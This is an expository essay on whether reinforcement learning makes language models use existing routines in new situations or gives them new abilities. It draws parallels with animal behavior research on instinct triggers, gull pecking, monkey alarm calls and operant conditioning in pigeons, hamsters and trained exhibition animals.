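# Does reinforcement learning on language models retune behavioral triggers or build new skills?

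## What is the difference between retuning a trigger and building a skill?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the answers that score well become more probable. This later stage makes models much better at mathematics and programming, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the models already had these abilities after text prediction and reward changed only when they use them, while others think reward also produces abilities the models lacked. Biologists have long asked a similar question about animals, many of which learn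 the cues that trigger their instincts.

### From text prediction to reward

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, has no settled habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, gave the right name, went on to the governor of Florida, and ended in fragments that resemble web page clutter. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of the presidency and stopped.

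Both models generate text one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one token according to them, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Each token also affects the ones after it, so a difference in the first few words can change the whole response.

Many developers now include a stage called mid-training when they make a base model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as an intermediate phase between pretraining and the later stages. It is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, and its data lean toward code, mathematics and instructions while keeping some general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the openly documented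 Olmo 3 models had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and then 100 billion of mid-training, in which the developers deliberately included written-out reasoning. If such a base model shows reasoning before it is trained with any reward, that reasoning may well come from mid-training.

Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. Trainers pair prompts with responses chosen beforehand, often from a stronger model, and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. Reinforcement learning instead uses responses that the model itself has sampled. The main Olmo 3 reasoning model went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. A variant called RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. RL-Zero is useful for this question because its differences from the base model cannot come from demonstrations chosen after mid-training.

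In each round of reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to each of several questions, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update changes the model's weights to make the better answers more probable. Lambert notes that training can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. When the score depends only on the outcome, it arrives after the last token and gives no direct information about which step made the answer right, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation.

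Many experiments on reasoning use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, two of them correct (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. These differences, rescaled by the spread of rewards in the group, determine how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves on 20 to 80 percent of attempts.

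Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories" (a trajectory is one complete attempt). The dispute about new skills begins with how much this limit rules out. The limit is real but looser than it sounds, because a successful attempt may contain a combination of steps that had hardly ever occurred before, and success on easy problems may change how the model handles hard ones.

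In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of pairs of responses. A request to explain opportunity cost needs this kind of scoring, since clarity and helpfulness have no answer key. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check produces the score instead. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a short script extracts the final number and gives a score of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs the program against test cases. Most of the evidence on retuning and skill building comes from RLVR, because these checks let researchers count exactly how often a model succeeds before and after training.

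### Trigger and routine

A dog can bark without lessons, but its owner can teach it when to bark by giving it food for barking at a stranger at the gate and none for barking at the neighbor's cat. The dog learns to bark on different occasions, while the bark itself doesn't change. The bark is a routine, an organized behavior that runs once something sets it off. The owner has retuned its trigger, which is the set of conditions that set it off. Teaching the same dog to pull open a cupboard and bring back a bottle is skill building, because the dog had no such sequence before, even if it could already pull, grip and carry. Skill building includes combining older routines into a new one that the dog can reuse.

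A language model checking its own arithmetic is a close parallel. Gandhi and colleagues used a number game called Countdown, in which a player must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. During training, the small model Qwen-2.5-3B would write that 8 times 35 is 280, "which is too high", and try another combination. The routine is to work out a result, compare it with the target and drop it if it does not match. The trigger is whatever in the preceding text raises or lowers the probability of such a check, perhaps a result just written down or an opening word that usually came before careful work in the training data.

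Reinforcement learning has retuned a trigger if the base model checks one result in twenty against its target and the trained model checks nearly all of them in the same way. If the base model never makes that check and the trained model does, reinforcement learning has built a skill. Which description fits can depend on the model. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B already verified and backtracked far more often than Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size. Both started with similarly low scores on Countdown, but the same training raised Qwen to about 60 percent and Llama to about 30.

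The closest published match to these terms is in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). It separates reasoning mechanisms (the "what"), such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal, from the heuristics that determine when each mechanism should run (the "when"). Retuning should not be part of the definition of reinforcement learning, though, because whether a given training run retunes triggers or builds skills has to be tested by experiment. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviors it would not have produced alone, while reward under tight constraints may only amplify behaviors that were already available.

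### Three hypotheses

The simplest position is the retuning hypothesis, which holds that reinforcement learning changes only the conditions under which a model runs its routines, not the routines themselves. It is a strict form of what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, the view that later training extracts potential the base model already has. Lambert expects that theory to hold only for light training and to fail for frontier models whose developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

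The joining hypothesis is that reward can also combine routines the base model already has into new ones. For example, a model might be able to apply functions f and g separately but fail at f(g(x)) until training on rewarded attempts produces a working procedure for passing g's output to f.

According to the creation hypothesis, reward can produce a routine even when the base model had none of its parts. This is the hardest of the three hypotheses to reconcile with the training loop, because a group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no learning signal. Creation could still happen in principle if the scoring gives partial credit, for example for passing a few of a program's tests, because the model could progress from one accidental partial success to the next.

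The answer helps predict what a trained model will do in situations nobody tested. If reinforcement learning only retunes triggers, the trained model can show only behaviors the base model already had, and a behavior that never appeared in testing may have lacked its trigger. If it also builds skills, even a thorough inventory of the base model's behaviors will miss some of what the trained model can do.

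### What each hypothesis predicts

The most common measure in this debate is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has an easy problem, which the base model solves on 10 percent of attempts, and a hard problem, which it never solves. Pure retuning raises the success rate on the easy problem to 60 percent and leaves the rate on the hard one at zero. Training that builds a skill produces the same gain on the easy problem but also raises the rate on the hard one to 5 percent.

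| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| After retuning | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| After building a skill | 32.5% | 70% | 99.7% |

The two trained models perform almost equally with one attempt per problem, but with a hundred, the base model catches up with the retuned model and remains far behind the one that built a new skill. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), which allows up to 512 attempts per problem, takes converging curves to mean that reward amplified existing skills, and a lasting gap to mean that it put together new ones. Retuning can even leave the trained model behind the base model at large numbers of attempts, if training makes it solve some problems almost every time but rarely produce the attempts that used to solve others.

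A lasting gap is weaker evidence than it looks, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the reason in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. Suppose a problem has five independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It then solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024, and a researcher who samples 128 attempts will see no successes about three times in four. If each step's success rate rises to 70 percent, the model solves the problem 0.7^5 of the time, or about 17 percent. Wang, Li and colleagues count this as a new capability because the problem was practically unsolvable before. But the base model could already do each step some of the time, and the improved model only does them more reliably, so the jump does not by itself show that the model has gained a routine.

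Pass@k on whole problems also can't distinguish joining from creation, since both hypotheses predict that the base model's score stays near zero. Researchers have to test the parts separately, which the base model can do if the joining hypothesis is right but not if the creation hypothesis is. The cleanest way to know what the parts are is to supply them in training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a model pretrained from scratch on chains of known rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so that researchers can classify each later step as a known rule, a valid shortcut or an error.

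A more direct test tries to bring the behavior out of the base model without training. Researchers can change the prompt, fix the first words of the response, or add a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that makes some behavior more likely. The retuning hypothesis predicts that such an intervention will recover most of the gain from training with reward. Joining predicts that it will bring out the parts but seldom the finished combination, and creation predicts that no such intervention will work. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its responses with two tokens, a paragraph break and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained with reward. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*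 (2026), which used other problems, forcing the opening word "Alright" recovered only 35 percent of the gain.

If an intervention elicits a routine, that is strong evidence that the model already had it, provided the intervention is too small to teach anything. Two tokens can hardly contain a method for solving equations, but several worked examples in the prompt might. Failure to elicit the routine is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the experimenters may not have found the right cue.

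Transfer to new tasks also helps distinguish the hypotheses. If training only retuned triggers, the model should improve wherever an existing routine helps and the context resembles training, but it may also start using the routine where it doesn't help. If training taught the model to combine existing skills, the gains should extend to longer combinations and to new material with the same structure, as long as the model has the component skills. Only the hypothesis that training creates new component skills predicts gains on tasks that require skills the base model lacked.

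Experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned individual functions without ever seeing them combined. Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn to combine them and apply this ability in new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved performance on arithmetic chains of three to five parts when the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, but not when it lacked them, even though the model could do the individual parts.

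## How do animals learn what should set off an innate behavior?

To test whether chicks learn the movements of dust bathing by practicing in dust, a biologist can raise a chick on a floor without any. If the chick still makes the movements, it didn't learn them that way, and the biologist can ask separately how chicks come to use them on dust and not on stones. Experiments of this kind on fowl, gulls and monkeys have mostly found that the movement or call appears early, nearly in its adult form. The range of things that trigger it takes days or years to settle.

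### Sign stimuli and behavior systems

The standard terms come from Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of ethology. A fixed action pattern is a movement that members of a species perform in much the same way each time, with little or no practice. A sign stimulus is the feature of an object or animal that sets the movement off. Lorenz and Tinbergen assumed that an innate releasing mechanism, a filter in the nervous system, responds to the sign stimulus and releases the movement. A newly hatched herring gull, for example, pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. The peck is the fixed action pattern, the spot is the sign stimulus, and the releasing mechanism is whatever in the chick's brain connects them.

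A fixed action pattern is therefore a routine, and the sign stimulus is usually only part of its trigger. A chick that has just eaten, for example, pecks less at the same bill.

Hogan (1994), in *Structure and development of behavior systems*, replaces the single releasing mechanism with several parts that can develop at different times. Perceptual mechanisms recognize things such as dust, food or an opponent. Central mechanisms combine that information with the animal's internal state and control when the behavior starts and how long it lasts. Motor mechanisms produce the individual movements. Each mechanism is an arrangement of neurons, not necessarily in one place, that Hogan infers from behavior. A behavior system is any organization of these parts that acts as a unit in some situations.

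The connections between the parts also have to develop. A chick could have working wing movements and a strong urge to bathe, but seeing dust would not make it bathe if its recognition of dust were not linked to that urge.

Hogan mostly avoids the word "innate", which has too many meanings, and calls a mechanism "prefunctional" if it develops without practice at its job. The term leaves open whether other kinds of experience affect that development. Hogan also defines a behavior system by its structure, regardless of its purpose. Animals often perform sexual behavior when no offspring can result, and by this definition it still counts as sexual behavior. The definition is useful here because a routine can count as complete and normal even in a situation where it achieves nothing.

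### Dustbathing without dust

A hen's dust bath lasts about half an hour. The bird pecks and rakes the ground with its bill, scratches with its feet, and squats. It then tosses dust into its feathers with vertical wing strokes, rubs its head in the dust and rolls on its side, often several times, before it stands up and shakes. The dust removes excess oils from the feathers. Chicks peck on the day they hatch, and the other movements appear over the next 10 to 12 days.

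Hogan describes an experiment with Vestergaard and Kruijt on junglefowl, the wild relatives of the domestic chicken. They raised some chicks with sand and grass and others on bare wire mesh, then compared their dustbathing at two months. The form of the movements, their frequency and their order over a whole bath were almost identical in the two groups. Some fine details of timing differed, possibly because the chicks on wire could not feel sand. Those chicks had never had dust in their feathers, so they cannot have learned the sequence from cleaner plumage or any other benefit of dust.

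The internal part of the trigger also works early. Eight-day-old chicks bathed more after a longer time without dust, and this effect stayed the same for at least four weeks. Hogan concludes from this that the central mechanism and its links to the movements develop prefunctionally. By 14 days, chicks bathed mostly around midday, as adults do, although less strictly. This rhythm fits Hogan's conclusion, but the study that found it did not compare chicks with and without experience of dust.

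Recognition of dust develops differently. Young chicks make bathing movements on almost any surface, including hard ground and stones. Kruijt also found that even the most favorable surroundings were not enough to set off bathing in young chicks. Hogan infers that early baths may depend only on internal factors, and that dust recognition becomes linked to the rest of the system well after the rest is working. Once a chick has bathed in sand, it must go longer without dust before it will make bathing movements on bare wire.

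Some materials become triggers more easily than others. Chicks much prefer fine black coal dust to white sand, and dark peat to sand or wood shavings. The preference for peat grew gradually, so something about bathing in it must matter. Hogan leaves open whether peat is preferred because it removes oil, because of how it feels in the feathers, or because it makes bathing easier.

Vestergaard and Hogan then raised chicks on wire and gave them regular sessions on coal dust, white sand or a skin covered with junglefowl feathers. In choice tests at one month, some birds from the feather group had developed a stable preference for bathing on feathers. Experience had led them to direct their ordinary bathing routine at a material that adults would not normally choose.

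Hogan suggests that this could explain feather pecking, a common problem on farms, where hens pull out their cage mates' feathers. Vestergaard, Kruijt and Hogan (1993), in *Feather pecking and chronic fear in groups of red junglefowl*, argued that chicks without suitable litter are more likely to come to treat feathers as dust. If so, giving chicks sand should prevent feather pecking. Huber-Eicher and Wechsler (1997), in *Feather pecking in domestic chicks*, found that sand did not prevent it, but that straw, which encourages chicks to forage, reduced it.

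In *What's in a peck?*, Dixon, Duncan and Mason (2008) found that hens peck in measurably different ways at food, dust, water and new objects. The severe pecks that remove feathers closely resembled foraging pecks and differed clearly from dustbathing pecks. They concluded that severe feather pecking comes from a frustrated urge to forage. Chicks can evidently learn to bathe on feathers, but that is probably not why hens pull them out. The object of a misplaced behavior may not show which routine the animal is running, but in this case the form of the movement did.

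Other behaviors of junglefowl show the same split between movement and target. When Kruijt raised chicks alone for a week and then let them meet, they fought with the complete set of movements, two to four weeks earlier than chicks raised in groups. But isolated chicks of that age also attacked a light bulb hanging in the cage, and older isolated males attacked their own tails. At about two months, young males directed incomplete sexual behavior at males and females equally often, and they limited it to females only after sexual experience.

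Experimenters can train an animal to perform an innate display in response to an almost arbitrary cue. A male Siamese fighting fish threatens its own reflection. Adler and Hogan paired a mirror with a weak electric shock until the shock set off the full aggressive display, and Farris used the same kind of procedure to make a red light set off courtship in Japanese quail. This is classical conditioning, in which a neutral event comes to set off a response because it repeatedly occurs with an event that already does. Hogan points out that these two results do not show where the new connection forms. The cue might act on the central mechanism, and so on the animal's whole readiness to fight or court, or directly on the movements.

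### What gull chicks peck at

Gull chicks beg by pecking at a parent's bill, and researchers can measure what triggers the pecking by showing chicks model heads and counting the pecks. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (Hailman, 1962) reports tests from a colony in North Carolina. Hailman showed each chick five painted, flat cardboard heads in random order, moving each one slightly in front of the chick for a minute.

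In the first series, ten chicks averaged 19.2 pecks a minute at a simple laughing gull head, 7.1 at a bill without a head and 1.1 at a head without a bill. The bill mattered more than the rest of the head, but the whole head drew more pecks than the two parts added together. Bill shape also mattered. In a second series with nine chicks, the standard bill and one with a more pointed tip each drew about 27 pecks, and a rounded or shortened bill about 10. In a third series, nine other chicks gave a detailed laughing gull head 23.3 pecks, a herring gull head 5.9 and a ring-billed gull head 4.3. A laughing gull head with white "food" in its bill drew only 1.9 and appeared to frighten the chicks.

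These chicks ranged from newly hatched to almost ready to fly, so the experiment cannot show whether they hatched with a preference for their own species or developed it over days of being fed by laughing gulls. Hailman went on to study how the response develops. *How an Instinct is Learned* (1969), his article for Scientific American, describes the pecking instinct as incomplete at hatching, with its normal development strongly affected by the chick's experience. A rough initial preference becomes sharper as the chick finds out which objects provide food.

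*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) reviews much of the evidence that learning sharpens innate triggers. Hailman and others trained chicks of two gull species to prefer a model of another species' head by giving them food along with it. A single black-headed gull chick raised by kittiwakes, a related species, had a kittiwake's pecking preferences by its third day. Food can strengthen the response to a model only if untrained chicks already peck at it to some extent.

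By five or six days of age, laughing gull chicks that had regularly seen model heads without being fed pecked at them much less than chicks new to the models did. They may have learned that no food came with the models, or they may simply have got used to them.

Hailman found that a chick's pecking accuracy also improves until it is three or four days old, even if it has lived in the dark. Chicks in the dark cannot practice aiming at anything they see, so the improvement must come largely from physical maturation. The number of well-aimed pecks at the parent's bill can therefore rise because the chick has matured, as well as because it has learned what to peck.

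Some of the chicks in Ross-Smith's own experiments on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, hatched in an incubator and had never seen an adult gull. Nine of these, 21 to 40 hours old, each saw six card heads in random order. One head was normal, and on the others Ross-Smith had removed or moved the red bill spot or the red at the corner of the mouth. No head drew significantly more pecks than any other. Only a thin red rod with white stripes, an exaggerated cue of a kind Tinbergen and Perdeck first studied, drew more. Nine chicks are too few to rule out a mild preference for the normal head. But the chicks did not largely ignore the altered heads, as they should have if they had a strict filter for a red spot in the right place.

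Chicks that had spent time with their parents showed signs of a more specific trigger. In 30 seconds, twenty of these chicks averaged about 17 pecks at both a flat card head and a real gull's head, and about 14 at a painted plastic cast. These differences could be due to chance. But heavier chicks, which were probably older, pecked more at the real head and less at the flat one. Ross-Smith suggests that they had begun to learn what their parents looked like, although very young chicks may also find flat, high-contrast shapes easier to see.

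A comparison among 85 incubator-hatched chicks shows how quickly the response can shift. All of them saw the same normal card head, but in different experiments. The head received 20.1 pecks in an experiment where most of the other models shared several features with the striped rod, and 10.4 in one where each altered head had only one such feature. None of these chicks had learned to associate the head with food. Ross-Smith's explanation is that the more exciting models raised pecking in general, so the difference is better evidence of a change in readiness to peck than of learned recognition.

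### Alarm calls at falling leaves

Adult vervet monkeys in East Africa have distinct alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other vervets climb trees at a leopard call, look up or run for cover at an eagle call, and stand on two legs to search the ground at a snake call. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney found that infants give recognizably different calls from early on but give them in response to far too many things. *The development of communication in alarm contexts in wild chimpanzees* (Dezecache, Crockford and Zuberbühler, 2019) reports that vervets under a year old may give the eagle call to geese, pigeons or falling leaves.

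Young vervet monkeys make mistakes about when to give alarm calls, but the mistakes stay within broad categories. *Comprehension of own and other species' alarm calls* (León, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023) reports that infants give leopard calls to many land mammals and snake calls to reptiles and snake-like objects. Over roughly their first four years, they narrow each call to the relevant predators. They need little learning to produce the calls, and experience mainly removes triggers.

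Dezecache and colleagues also mention that young animals may call at more species because more species can harm them. That might explain a call at a small bird of prey, but it hardly explains one at a leaf. In *Juvenile vervet monkeys rely on others when responding to danger*, Mohr, van de Waal and colleagues (2023) showed small, unfamiliar models of birds of prey to juvenile vervets in South Africa. Only nine of the 69 monkeys that took part in the 40 trials called, and all nine were juveniles. The juveniles stayed silent in 10 of 11 trials with their mothers nearby and called more often near siblings, but the samples were too small to show that calling depended on who was nearby.

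The most detailed counts come from sooty mangabeys, ground-living monkeys in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast. León and colleagues followed individuals for 310 hours and recorded what the monkeys called at. The researchers counted only the first call of each episode, to exclude calls from young monkeys copying an adult's alarm.

| Age group | First calls | At confirmed dangers | At potential dangers | At unlikely threats |
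|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young juveniles (1–2 years) | 26 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Old juveniles (3–4 years) | 17 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Subadults | 19 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Adults | 29 | 23 | 5 | 1 |

The mangabeys' mistakes also followed categories. They gave leopard calls only to mammals, eagle calls only to birds, and snake calls to reptiles, toads, small logs and dry leaves. Adults gave snake calls only to two kinds of viper, while juveniles gave them to seven kinds of animal or object.

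Observers of natural encounters cannot count how many harmless animals each age group saw and ignored. *Acquisition of predator knowledge in sooty mangabeys* (2023) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by showing monkeys of all ages the same models of dangerous vipers and harmless snakes. Young juveniles called at both kinds, although they were the slowest to respond. Adults reacted faster to the vipers and never called at the harmless snakes. All the young juveniles and some of the older ones looked back and forth between the model and other group members.

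León and colleagues saw similar glances when they played recorded alarm calls to mangabeys. Of 14 young juveniles that heard calls from their own species, six responded appropriately for the predator and six looked at an adult. Of 13 adults, 12 responded correctly and none looked at another adult. The monkeys also understood calls before they used them correctly. By age three or four, their responses to calls no longer differed significantly from adults', but they were still calling at harmless animals.

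Looking at an adult gives a young monkey a chance to learn, but doesn't show that it learned. León, Thiriau and colleagues (2022) tested for learning in *Acquisition of predator knowledge from alarm calls via one-trial social learning*. They showed mangabeys a model with features of both a snake and a leopard while playing either a snake alarm or a leopard alarm. Adults treated the model as harmless whichever alarm they heard. Juveniles categorized it according to the alarm after a single exposure, and the ten that were retested more than a year later still responded the same way. The call had linked a new object to defensive behaviors the monkeys already had.

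Vervets may also learn to use calls this quickly. Deshpande, Van Boekholt and Zuberbuhler (2022), in *Preliminary evidence for one-trial social learning of vervet monkey alarm calling*, dragged a toy caterpillar or a toy horse past groups of wild vervets, with or without recorded leopard alarms. They later showed the toy to individual monkeys without playing alarms. Juveniles that had first seen the caterpillar with alarms inspected it for 114 seconds on average, compared with 40 seconds for those that had seen it without. The first group also gave it more leopard calls. Both groups gave it snake calls, perhaps because it moved along the ground somewhat like a snake. The new association with leopards therefore did not replace the older tendency to give snake calls.

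The study is preliminary, as its title says. The comparison of leopard calls involved only 12 juveniles, and a broken speaker forced the researchers to change their design. They also presented each combination of toy and sound to only one group of monkeys, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the alarms from differences between groups.

Green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, apparently need no practice to give an alarm call to a threat overhead, and they can quickly learn a new sound as a trigger for taking cover. Researchers had never observed them giving alarm calls to birds of prey, but when the monkeys first saw a drone overhead, they immediately gave calls much like the eagle alarms of East African vervets. After a few exposures, the sound of the drone alone made them search the sky and run for cover.

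### What the cases share, and where they differ

In every behavior system that Hogan reviews in fowl, the movements develop before they are first used, but recognizing their proper object takes at least some experience. The gull and monkey studies mostly show the same pattern. Hogan thinks this is probably because circuits for movement finish organizing earlier, before the outside world can affect them, rather than because moving and perceiving are basically different.

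Research on the visual system of cats supports that view at the level of neurons. Signals from the eye pass through a relay in the brain, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to the visual cortex. Waves of spontaneous firing guide the wiring from the eye to the relay before birth, and what the kitten sees guides the wiring from the relay to the cortex after its eyes open. If a kitten can use only one eye at a time during this later period, most cells in its visual cortex end up responding to only one eye. Hogan notes that the connections change by the same mechanism in both places, whether the activity is spontaneous or comes from what the kitten sees. Applying this to dust recognition is an analogy, because the cat experiments concern vision in general and not the trigger of any particular instinct.

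Experience sometimes shapes the routine as well, as we would expect if timing is what matters. A young white-crowned sparrow has to hear its species' song and later adjust its own voice to match what it remembers. Birds that have lost their hearing never produce anything close to normal song. The sparrow is building a skill, whereas a male cowbird sings normally even when raised alone. Social experience can also disrupt a routine that would have developed without it. Black-headed gulls raised alone or in large groups develop a normal display posture, but those raised with only two or three companions sometimes develop an abnormal one.

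Triggers do not always become narrower with age, either. Dezecache and colleagues showed a remote-controlled model spider to young wild chimpanzees. Two of the eight infants gave an alarm call, compared with seven of the eight juveniles. The infants may have been unable to make the call yet, or felt safe close to their mothers. Whatever the reason, young chimpanzees did not start out calling at everything, which young vervets seem to do.

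The cases also differ in what corrects the animal. The gull chick learns largely from getting food, so its learning is the closest of the three to training with rewards. The bathing chick learns from some consequence of the bath that researchers have yet to identify. A young monkey that calls at a pigeon receives no obvious reward or penalty, and learning from its own mistakes with leopards would be dangerous, so it relies heavily on what older monkeys do. In *Socially scripted vocal learning in primates*, Zuberbühler, León and colleagues argue more generally that theories of gradual learning by reinforcement, which rest on experiments with isolated laboratory animals, poorly explain how primates learn in the wild.

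## What happens when animals are trained with rewards?

Training animals with food or water is the closest counterpart to reinforcement learning on a language model. In this training, which psychologists call operant conditioning, a reward follows some of the animal's actions, and those actions become more frequent. Hogan argues that most operant conditioning forms no new movements. A pigeon that gets grain for pecking a disc could already peck before training. The grain connects the peck to the bird's hunger, and if the trainer gives water instead, the same movement becomes connected to thirst.

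Paul Schiller noticed something similar in chimpanzees that had to get food that was out of reach. Many of the ways they handled objects to get it had appeared before they served any purpose. Male junglefowl also perform two of their courtship displays in other situations first, and use them in courtship only once they have sexual experience. In both species, an existing routine acquires a new trigger, and Hogan thinks operant conditioning explains this change well in the junglefowl.

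### Pecking at a light

Researchers in the 1960s usually taught a pigeon to peck a lit disc, called a key, by rewarding the bird step by step for coming closer. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes how Brown and Jenkins discovered in 1968 that pigeons will peck the key without this training. In their experiment, the key lit up, and when it went dark a feeder delivered grain, whatever the bird had done. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, and most of them started between trials 20 and 40. Psychologists call this autoshaping.

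A bird that happens to peck just before the grain arrives might learn that pecking brings grain, even though it doesn't. That could explain later pecks but not the first one, so Brown and Jenkins focused on when the first peck occurred. Pigeons that got the grain before the light, or at times unrelated to it, did not reliably peck.

Williams and Williams then lit a key for six seconds and gave grain only if the pigeon didn't peck it. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start began to peck, and nine kept pecking, though their rates varied a good deal. Other pigeons, which had previously gotten grain by pecking, pecked slightly less under the new rule but continued for more than 1,000 trials. Pecking can't have been a method of getting food, because it prevented the food from coming.

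Lewon and Domjan treat these results as classical conditioning, with the light as a signal for food, and the form of the peck supports this interpretation. In 1973 Jenkins and Moore reported that when a key signals grain, pigeons peck it with the bill open, as if seizing a seed. When a key signals water, they touch it with the bill nearly closed, as if drinking. Rats lick and gnaw a lever that appears just before food, but mostly sniff and paw at one that appears just before rewarding brain stimulation.

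However, the animal does not always treat the signal as it treats the reward. Hogan describes an experiment by Wasserman in which chicks in a cool chamber saw a key light up shortly before a heat lamp came on. The chicks approached the key, pecked at it and snuggled against it, as they would to get a hen to warm them. They never behaved this way toward the lamp, which hung out of reach. The key had apparently become a trigger for this warmth-seeking routine. The animal's response also depends on the kind of signal. Rats approach a light that comes before food, but they go to the food cup when they hear a clicker that comes before food.

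Brown and Jenkins produced autoshaping without making food depend on any action. Lewon and Domjan argue that the same kind of learning can also occur in operant conditioning, whenever a trainer rewards an action. A rat that presses a lever for food sees and feels the lever each time before the food comes, and no experimenter can design the task without some cue like this. Rewards can therefore strengthen the action that earned them and also turn nearby objects into triggers for routines that go with that kind of reward, whether or not those routines help.

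Only the strengthening of successful actions has a direct counterpart in GRPO. If a model earns the reward on some attempts and forfeits it on others, GRPO makes the forfeiting attempts less likely, whereas a pigeon keeps pecking even when pecking forfeits the reward.

### Hamsters that barely wash for food

Reward increases some of an animal's existing routines more than others. *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters* (Shettleworth, 1978) summarizes experiments published in 1973 and 1975 in which hungry hamsters got food for performing a particular action. Food increased digging, bar pressing, rearing on their hind legs and scrabbling at the walls with their forepaws. It had little or no effect on how often they washed their faces, scratched themselves or left scent marks, although hamsters do all of these without training.

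The hamsters in those experiments were hungry and in an unfamiliar place, and both conditions suppress grooming. Shettleworth therefore repeated the training with well-fed hamsters in their home cages, using four animals each for rearing, scrabbling and face washing. At first, a hamster earned a sunflower seed for each second of its assigned action, and Shettleworth raised the requirement as it improved. The hamsters trained to rear or scrabble soon did so almost continuously and routinely collected 90 or more seeds in a 20-minute session, but one of the scrabblers lost interest and spent most of its last sessions sleeping and grooming. Face washing increased only slightly, though it had started at about the same rate as scrabbling.

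Shettleworth concludes that the face-washing hamsters had still learned to associate washing with seeds. They washed for shorter and shorter periods, often for less than the one second needed to earn a seed, and they did much of this washing near the feeder. On this account, starting to wash made a hamster expect food, and the expectation cut the washing short. Shettleworth leaves open whether washing is also harder to associate with food.

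Rewarding hamsters with strips of nest paper produced the same difference. They generally earned 50 or more strips a session by rearing or scrabbling, but fewer than five by washing. Shettleworth then sprayed five other hamsters with water, which made them wash far more often, but rewarding them with paper did not increase their washing further. Consequences can still change how much hamsters wash, because punishment affected washing more than rearing. Whether reward can retune a routine evidently depends on how the routine fits with what the animal does when it expects the reward, as well as on whether the animal can perform it.

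### Raccoons, pigs and coins

A routine that fits the reward too well can also displace a behavior the trainer has already taught. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes several such failures from the Brelands' business training animals for exhibitions, shops and television. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success.

Trainers rewarded a raccoon with food for picking up coins and dropping them into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a coin. Once the trainers added the box, the raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it back out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the trainers required two coins per reward, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing grew worse although it brought no food, and the trainers abandoned the display.

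Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They did it quickly and neatly at first, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with its snout and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not get enough to eat during the day.

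Chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide to get a reward. At least a fifth of them began to drag capsules back into the cage and pound them on the floor, which brought no reward. Almost all of these birds had pecked properly while the capsules lay still, but began dragging and pounding them when the capsules started to roll toward them. Other chickens had learned to pull a loop that swung a bat at a small ball. When the trainers removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the moving ball all over the playing field, although they had never been able to reach it before.

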